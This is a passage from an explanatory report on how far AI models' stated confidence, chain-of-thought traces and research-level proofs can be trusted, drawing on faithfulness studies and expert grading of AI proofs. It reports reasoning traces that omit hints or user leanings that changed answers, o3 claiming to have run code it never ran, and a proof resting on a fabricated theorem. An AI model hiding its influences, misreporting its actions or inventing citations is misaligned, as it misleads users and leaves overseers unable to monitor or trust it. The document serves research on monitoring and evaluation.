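The bracket is smallest when q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence.

Suppose a model's reward is its score for correctness minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% earns 0.04 points on average and stating 90% loses 0.45. Ordinary training for correctness would give an average of 0.2 points in both cases. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

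The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on either mathematics problems or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from HotpotQA so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error, ordinary reward | Error, calibrated reward | Discrimination, ordinary | Discrimination, calibrated |
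|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 37 points | 3 points | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 46 points | 21 points | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 26 points | 10 points | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 49 points | 25 points | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Accuracy on the training material barely changed. With the ordinary reward, the model was no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, so the improvement in telling them apart may matter more to readers than the improvement in calibration. Most of the gain came from the new reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34.

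On new subjects, the benefit was only partial. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high, and that the model could still express high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. Extra training on worked examples of uncertainty reduced the error on new subjects to 18 points, but accuracy there fell to 44%, compared with 51% without it. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2022 study, models trained to predict whether they knew an answer could partly do this on new tasks, but their calibration was worse there.

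Larger models might transfer calibration to new problems better than a small model from 2024. Developers can reward a model for well-calibrated confidence only on problems with known answers, so they have to hope that the calibration carries over to unsolved research questions.

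## Does written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A reader who can't rely on a stated percentage may turn to the model's reasoning instead. Most leading models now write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. Experiments only partly support treating this trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. Traces tend to be informative about long calculations that a model can't do without writing them down, but much less so about simple influences, such as a user's hint about the answer they expect.

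### How models learn to write a trace

Written reasoning began as a prompting technique. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how researchers in 2022 got better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems by showing models worked examples or simply telling them to "think step by step". Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write the steps without being prompted because developers have trained them to.

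In this training, the model writes some intermediate text, called a trace, and then an answer in a marked place, and usually a program scores only the answer (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). A trace with two errors that cancel out therefore earns the same reward as a flawless one. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that such training gives models an incentive to write faithful traces.

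Written reasoning can still raise accuracy, because the model reads what it has already written. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, and then it only has to add the two numbers. Without the written steps, it would have to work out these intermediate results all at once.

Irrelevant text can also improve accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multiplication, multi-step arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. The models had to answer immediately, but in some runs the researchers first inserted a sequence of irrelevant text, such as a list of animals. The best sequences raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, although others lowered it. Each sequence was the same for every problem, so it could not have contained the steps of a solution.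 With older models, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) had found no gain from replacing the written reasoning with a row of full stops. Irrelevant text still helps much less than ordinary written reasoning, but an improvement in accuracy does not by itself show that the model used the meaning of what it wrote.

### Three separate questions

Suppose a user writes that they think the Volga is longer than the Danube and asks whether they are right. The model writes that the Volga is about 3,500 km long and the Danube about 2,850 km, adds that it has checked both figures in an atlas, and answers yes.

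Anyone who knows the lengths can confirm from the text that the comparison is valid. But the model might have agreed with whatever the user believed, in which case the lengths did not decide the answer. Testing this requires changing the user's message, the trace or the inside of the model and seeing whether the answer changes. Only a record of the model's actions can show whether it opened an atlas. Passing any one of these checks does not mean that a trace would pass the others.

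### The hint test

The most common test of what caused an answer plants a hint in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The procedure was:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
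4. Check whether the trace in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they found that cues such as a pattern in the example answers could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hints were longer than those that mentioned them, so a longer trace is not a sign of more faithful reasoning.

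Young used 498 questions and several types of hint. The text hints changed the answer about a third of the time, giving 10,276 cases. He judged each case twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once by searching for telltale words and referring unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table shows half of the models he tested.

| Model | Hint acknowledged, Claude as judge | Hint acknowledged, word search and panel |
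|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other, so the exact figures are not very reliable. They also don't show that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints since Chen and colleagues' study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in that study and 75% in Young's, but Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a different standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

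With Claude as the judge, models acknowledged a hint 79% of the time when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% when it was the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and 36% when it was a claim that they had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. People who ask research questions rarely include an answer key, but they often mention what they or their supervisor believe. If the model then argues for that belief without acknowledging that the user stated it, the argument looks like independent confirmation.

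Models that can read a user's files may pick up hints that the user never meant to give. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browser history, and appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call (a request by the model to other software, which the researchers had written in advance).

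When an answer matched the user's leaning, the researchers checked whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded one less often when the evidence was raw, and less often when it came through a tool than in a message. That second gap was 77 percentage points for OLMo 3.1-32B and 8 for GLM 5.2, and telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Some traces may record no such decision because the answer matched by chance, since each question had two sides and answers matched the user's leaning only about half the time.

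Traces can also be unfaithful when no artificial hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. If a model answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is X smaller than Y?", at least one of its arguments is a rationalisation. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

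### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint test wrongly treats omissions as misreporting. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, so no readable account could list every influence on its answer. A trace might omit the hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly.

In one study, three small models took the hint test and failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. Replacing the traces that omitted the hint with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. When the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to it, so many traces mattered even though they omitted the hint. Removing many others changed nothing.

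In another experiment, the models wrote many traces for the same question. With the professor hint, there was a close to 90% chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B would mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single traces are incomplete. But the measure is generous, because a reader normally sees one trace. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time. Extra traces made little difference for hints in the form of metadata or black squares.

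They used causal mediation analysis to separate a hint's effect through the trace from its direct effect. Even when a trace did not mention the hint, some of the hint's influence passed through it, because the hint changed the argument the model wrote and the argument then changed the answer. Such a trace is a cause of the answer, but a reader would not learn from it why the model argued for that side. The objection therefore shows that a failed hint test does not make a trace worthless, but it does little to help someone who wants to know whether their own opinion influenced the answer.

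### Training on the wrong traces

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University asked whether models need meaningful traces to learn from. Natural language is too ambiguous for a program to check every step, so Valmeekam and colleagues used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A*, a standard search algorithm, solves such a maze by repeatedly extending the most promising route. Its trace lists each cell it considers, so a program can verify it line by line.

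The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the correct traces and solutions, and others from swapped traces, where each maze came with its own solution but another maze's trace. The table shows how both groups did on new mazes of the type they had trained on.

| Type of maze | Training material | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
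| Branching, without loops | Solutions only | 10% | – |
| Branching, without loops | Correct traces | 80% | 98% |
| Branching, without loops | Swapped traces | 83% | 0% |
| Cave-like, with loops | Correct traces | 56% | 81% |
| Cave-like, with loops | Swapped traces | 89% | 0% |

Models trained on the swapped traces did at least as well as those trained on correct traces, and far better than the one trained on solutions alone, even though the swapped traces were useless as descriptions of the maze. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that the model may need only a consistent pattern to fit. Kambhampati compares the intermediate text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

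Further training that rewarded only correct solutions sometimes made valid traces less common, even as accuracy rose. On the cave-like mazes, the correct-trace model's accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. On the branching mazes, accuracy also rose, but the share with a valid trace stayed at about 98%.

These experiments prove that traces can be useful without being meaningful, but they are weaker evidence that the traces of large models are meaningless. A model that writes the trace for the wrong maze has to find the right path in its internal computation, so these mazes must have been easy enough to solve without written intermediate results. Many research problems presumably are not. The models also had about 380 million parameters and had never seen ordinary language, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely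 consistent results after retraining an existing model with 8 billion parameters. In the model that learned correct traces for branching mazes, a right answer almost always came with a valid trace, which is a strong association but not the perfect match the researchers looked for.

### A mirage outside familiar problems?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that models imitate reasoning they have seen and fail when a problem departs from it. The researchers trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. For each problem, the model applies two operations in a row and writes the intermediate string before its answer.

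In these tests, correct reasoning steps didn't guarantee a correct answer, or vice versa. The models got every problem entirely right when the combination of operations was in the training data, but only 0.01% right when the same two operations were combined in a new way. On the new combination, their reasoning steps were always correct, but their final answers were almost always wrong. Models trained to rotate and shift in one order and tested on the other always wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result.

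"Mirage" is too strong a word for what these results show about current systems. Most of the models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and training on only two operations does little to teach a model how to combine operations in general. The model adapted quickly after training on a very small amount of data on the new combination, about 0.015%. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and report the same dependence on training data. But leading models have been trained on an enormous variety of problems, so far fewer questions are as unfamiliar to them as the new combination was to these small models. Researchers have to test directly how well leading models handle altered problems.

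Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to qualify their successes with theories about how they do it. That is reasonable when someone can check the result, for example by running a program. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replies that people need right answers for the right reasons to trust these systems, including in fields where answers are hard to check. Her point applies most to a reader who wants to rely on the model's next answer, because an unreliable method can get one problem right and a very similar one wrong.

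### When traces do real work

A model's internal activity can show whether its answer is settled before the trace reaches it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Probes are small programs that, here, predict the model's final answer from its internal activity at any point in the trace. The researchers also interrupted each model partway through and made it answer immediately, and they used another model to identify which answer, if any, the trace had indicated so far.

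On general-knowledge questions, the probes and the forced answers were already accurate near the start of the trace, while the model reading the trace could not yet predict the answer. For much of the deliberation on these questions, the model wrote as if undecided, though the probes could already predict its answer. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually as the trace grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the probes and the model reading the trace improved at almost the same rate on these questions, so the written steps were apparently moving DeepSeek-R1 towards its answer. The contrast between the two kinds of question was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B.

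Stopping the models once the probes were confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and up to 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and statements of sudden realisation occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probes detected a large shift towards a different answer. A phrase like "wait, that can't be right" is therefore evidence of such a shift, although the shifts did not consistently coincide with the words.

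The strongest evidence that traces can be informative comes from a harder version of the hint test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the usual hints are too easy, because a model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything about it in its trace. METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues of varying difficulty. Some clues required a calculation, and others hid the answer in a brainteaser inside an email. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so models were very unlikely to guess them.

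METR tested which clues required written reasoning by measuring how often a model could solve each clue in isolation without writing out its reasoning. Among 21,272 runs with clues that models could not use without a written trace, only three traces plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found in 2025 that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well.

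METR's standard is looser than the ordinary hint test's. A trace passes if it shows every major step, even if it gives a false account of where the steps came from. In one of METR's invented examples, the trace attributes the numbers to a dream but still passes because it contains the whole calculation. When judged strictly on whether they mentioned the clue, models were unreliable even on difficult clues.

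METR also had o3 read traces, without seeing any clue, and judge whether the model had used one. o3 flagged 99.3% of the traces where the model had used a clue and 3.8% of those where it had not. A flag was therefore strong evidence of clue use (a likelihood ratio of about 26), even in many cases where this was not stated in the trace. The models were from 2025, and their prompts pushed them to use the clues. o3 was also looking for one particular kind of shortcut, and a reader who doesn't know what to look for would probably do worse.

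Research questions often require long derivations, so the model's written reasoning should usually contain the main steps. Readers should be more careful about anything the model could have settled without writing, such as whether to agree with the user, or a familiar conclusion that it recalled and then argued for. The amount a model can settle this way is growing. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can reliably follow information through five or six linked steps without writing anything down. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its models' written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

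### Claims about what the model did

A trace or an answer may also describe actions, such as running a program, searching a database or rechecking a result. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code when it had not. This is unsurprising, because models learn from text that includes many accounts by people who did run a calculation, and a reward for the right final answer does not depend on whether such a claim is true. When a model can use tools, the software around it can log every program it runs, and that log is much better evidence of what the model did than its own description.

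Final answers also contain less evidence of a hint's influence than traces do. In Young's study, words related to the hint appeared in about 88% of the traces where the hint had changed the answer, but in only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them only to select one of four options, so a short answer that didn't mention the hint was not necessarily an attempt to hide it. Whatever the reason, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the evidence that a hint had influenced them.

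OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so readers often have to rely on summaries. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, Bubeck said that the company had released the model's chain of thought. Quanta Magazine points out that the document was a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with help from another OpenAI model. A summary like this can help a mathematician follow the proof, but it is poor evidence of how the model found it, because the editing may have removed false starts, unexplained jumps and other clues.

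## What do experts find when they check research-level answers?

When neither a stated percentage nor a reasoning trace can settle whether an answer is right, an expert has to check it. The most thorough checks so far have been in mathematics. In early 2025, leading models struggled to write rigorous proofs for a high-school olympiad. By October 2026, one system could prove nine out of ten unpublished research results. Other systems in the same tests still got many proofs wrong, usually without warning that something was missing.

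### Olympiad proofs

Some competitions that developers use to test models ask only for a final answer. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, has only whole-number answers, and models were already doing impressively well on it by early 2025. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of the best reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and had people grade the solutions. It concluded that the models had substantial limitations in writing rigorous proofs.

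That finding was soon out of date. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). OpenAI reports in *First Proof submissions* that it scored 35 out of 42 points at the same Olympiad. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93.4% of the competition problems in the comparison by Petrov and colleagues.

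Olympiad problems are a limited guide to research, though. Each one is designed for a talented teenager to solve in an hour or two, and models can train on decades of past problems and solutions.

### The first ten research problems

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians launched First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. *First Proof* (2026) presented ten questions that its authors had already answered with proofs of up to five pages. They had not published the proofs, so no model could have learned them in training. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week later. The test covered only the last and best-defined stage of research, in which someone has already worked out exactly what to prove.

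The organisers tried the problems on several systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review.

OpenAI also tried the problems, mostly with a model that was still in training, and changed its count of the proofs that had a high chance of being correct. One count listed problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, while the other, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, also included problem 2. OpenAI had consulted experts for both counts, so even with specialists' help it was hard to tell how many of the proofs were right.

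The attempt was also a poor measure of what the model could do alone. OpenAI says it passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. Other outsiders seem to have spent a week in dialogue with a model before submitting a proof. The organisers did not verify how independently the systems worked or formally grade the results.

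### The second batch

For the next round, the organisers ran the systems themselves on ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that prompt a model, give it tools and manage repeated attempts. Two of the harnesses, ProofCouncil and the UCLA Moonshot Harness, relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. The third, Princeton's Momus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

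Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. About 30 specialists met for two days in June 2026 to referee 39 anonymised solutions, with two or three referees for each. They used four grades:

- Essentially flawless, where any disagreement was about style.
- Minor revisions, where a specialist could fix the errors so easily that nobody would need to review the correction.
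- Major revisions, where the strategy might work but needed significant repair.
- Reject, where the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as a pass. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written or referenced.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
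| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | – | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
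| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passes | 6 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Cost | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. ProofCouncil has no grade for problem 6 because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from producing a solution. *ProofCouncil* (2026) leaves that problem out and reports that the system solved six of the other nine, compared with four for GPT-5.5 Pro alone. Technical faults also affected Momus, so its one passing solution may understate what it can do.

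These pass rates would probably be higher on ordinary research questions of similar length. Before choosing the problems, the organisers had contributors try them on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. The organisers discarded two other problems because the answers followed quickly from existing papers.

An answer could also pass without being complete. Problem 3 was to find the values of a probability for which a certain inequality holds. The contributors themselves had proved the inequality only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a known conjecture. ProofCouncil did not find this connection but settled many other values, partly with an argument that appears to be new.

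We don't know how often the referees let errors through. The editors' summaries mention no case where one referee would have passed a solution that another would have failed, which is encouraging. But the referees finished in two days, and such reviews normally take half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. People's proofs are not perfect at this stage either. A specialist had checked each contributor's own solution beforehand, and some contributors revised theirs as a result.

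### Detail in the wrong places

The referees repeatedly found that solutions went through the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a crucial claim to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

The referees found GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to problem 8 generally lucid and readable. But it covered easy material at length and the most important step in one vague paragraph, which cited well-known works that had nothing to do with the claim. The UCLA system's correct solution to problem 9 also explained an easy step, that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1.

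Human experts skip steps too, but they usually skip the ones their readers could fill in. Models may have learned phrases like "by standard arguments" without learning when they are justified. A reader who samples a few passages of such a proof and finds them careful and correct learns very little, because most of the text concerns the easy parts. The reader has to find and check the hardest step, which may take nearly as much knowledge as writing the proof.

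On problem 3, the UCLA system and GPT-5.5 Pro made much the same mistake. Both relied on a pair of similar lemmas, which they attributed to papers where the referees could not find them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas. The UCLA system also ran on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the agreement between the two solutions was not independent confirmation, though someone who compared them might have taken it for that.

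Writing quality was a poor guide to correctness. One referee said the UCLA system's solution to problem 6 powered through in a "stream of consciousness style", and another said it was quite difficult to check line by line, but its mathematics was flawless. On problem 7, a referee judged the same system's solution the most poorly written of the four, but it was also correct.

Some systems admitted that a proof was incomplete. The editors' summaries mention an admission in five of the 22 solutions that failed, though one of the five was then written largely as if it were complete. The summaries mention no admission in the other 34 solutions, and half of those passed. Three of the five admissions came from Momus, whose developers traced some of its disclaimers to the technical faults.

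None of the warnings came from GPT-5.5 Pro, which failed on five problems. OpenAI supplied its prompt, which included the instruction to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". This may well have made the model less likely to report failure, so a different prompt might have produced more warnings.

Even correct solutions often failed to credit earlier work. Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, which adapted a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had recently published. All three passing solutions followed his paper, and ProofCouncil's solution copied parts of it line by line, including the labels, without citing it. Systems generally did best when a problem resembled published results, so a correct proof was not always evidence of an original idea.

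### A fabricated theorem and an admired proof

Problem 4 came from Larry Guth, a geometer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It asks for a proof that a four-dimensional box can be mapped onto another, without stretching any surface area, only if their side lengths satisfy certain inequalities. GPT-5.5 Pro's solution presented a "Quoted Theorem", which it attributed to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such result. The theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial.

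All three referees noticed the error. A non-specialist could have caught it by looking up the cited proposition, but many readers would not have checked a precise reference to a paper by the leading authority on the problem. The solution cost about $10. ProofCouncil's attempt at the same problem cost $951 and also failed, but it made some real progress and reported clearly that it had not proved the main result.

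ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem concerns an equation like the one for heat spreading along a rod, but with constant random disturbances and a sharp extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero. The contributors asked whether the system could have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The push is too irregular for the usual methods, and three mathematicians with complementary expertise had needed four to five weeks to prove that the system cannot have more than one.

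ProofCouncil first used a recent technique, the stochastic sewing lemma, to show that the irregular push's effect stays small enough to control. It could then treat the push as a small change to a simpler equation with a single known equilibrium, and finish the proof by classical methods. The contributors had used the same lemma differently, and ProofCouncil's approach established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, although it left some notation undefined and didn't explain in advance why its first lemma mattered.

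GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, also claimed a complete proof of problem 5. It identified the key point but tried to settle it by citing a theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions, and ruling those out was the main difficulty. The editors thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. The two solutions used largely the same model and claimed the same result, and the main difference was that this one had not done the hardest step.

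### The third batch

The organisers tested five systems on ten more problems in October 2026, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a declined problem scored zero, so a wrong proof could score lower than declining. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports how many problems each system passed, with an average score of at least 0.5. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind the systems.

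| System | Main model | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that the cost also fell, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for OpenAI's model on its own. *From Solvers to Research* warns that the results can't be compared exactly with June's because the problems and the scoring rule were different. Still, the new scoring rule alone is unlikely to explain an improvement this large.

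GPT-6 Astra's results also varied a lot with the harness. It passed on seven problems alone, nine as part of ProofCouncil, and four as part of MerLean, where it shared the work with another model. Knowing which model wrote a proof is therefore not enough to judge how reliable the proof is likely to be.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, which Anthropic supplied, used the option to decline and submitted nothing for five problems. Three of its five submissions passed (60%), compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra. Declining may have spared the referees some wrong proofs, but it did not make the proofs Siege submitted more trustworthy than GPT-6 Astra's. Five submissions are too few to say much more.

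Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model, cost about $2,000 to run, and every solution it submitted had major errors. The penalty for wrong answers evidently works only if a system can detect when its proof is likely to be wrong.

Solutions with correct mathematics often had weak citations or exposition. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions also had negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. With the best system in this test, readers were more likely to find good reasoning in a poorly written answer than the usual problem of bad reasoning in a polished one.

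### Open-ended questions in AI research

First Proof gives a system an exact statement to prove. Researchers more often begin with a broad question and have to decide what to investigate, which experiments would be informative and when the evidence is strong enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on this kind of work. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' work.

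The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. They could not make substantial progress on the research questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The working software and completed experiments made the research look rigorous, much as careful routine steps do in a failed proof. A reviewer who checked only that the code ran would have overrated the research.

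Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders because ordinary peer review is overstretched, inconsistent and often poor. These authors had spent months on the same question and knew where the difficulties lay. They might have undervalued an approach unlike their own, though this risk is smaller with a proof because graders can check an unfamiliar proof step by step. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since, so the study is better evidence of how an agent's engineering skill and research judgment can differ than of what agents can do now.

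### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It described them as raw research data and warned that some could contain errors. The claims include major results in number theory, geometry and theoretical computer science. Specialists have examined only a small part of the claims.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs or correcting claims in some of them, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. But a later Infobae article, *OpenAI publica 700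 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only errors found quickly, and the true error rate could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that have no formal version in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step.

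About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. If a statement doesn't match, the program may have verified a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This risk looks small for one of the most important claims, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

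Other results depend on manuscripts that nobody has confirmed. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions is 62 pages long and relies on two new results from the same release. If either fails, the proof will need repair even if it contains no mistakes of its own. The sign error had already spread from one manuscript to two others in this way.

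Checking is slow partly because experts have so much to read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven struck him as relevant, and only one had been formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. He might have discarded a correct proof because of its writing, since correct solutions in First Proof were often badly written too.

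The 372 groups are the results that OpenAI considered significant after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one group for every 11 problems, and OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the published problems. Sutherland wants the company to also name the problems that the model failed to solve. Mathematicians could then see which kinds of problem it fails on, but they would need the failed attempts themselves to learn how often its confident proofs are wrong.

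## Which methods can verify a model's reasoning?

Mathematicians cannot read every proof that models write, so researchers also use checks that need less expert time. A verifier is any person, model or program that judges whether an answer or a step is correct. Apart from experts, the main verifiers are answer keys, model graders, programs that check formal proofs, and tests that run code. Each checks only part of what a reader wants to know, and several have had serious errors.

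### Answer keys

The easiest check is to compare a model's final answer with a known one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes this check for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, and earns one point if the answer is correct. The model is also asked to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

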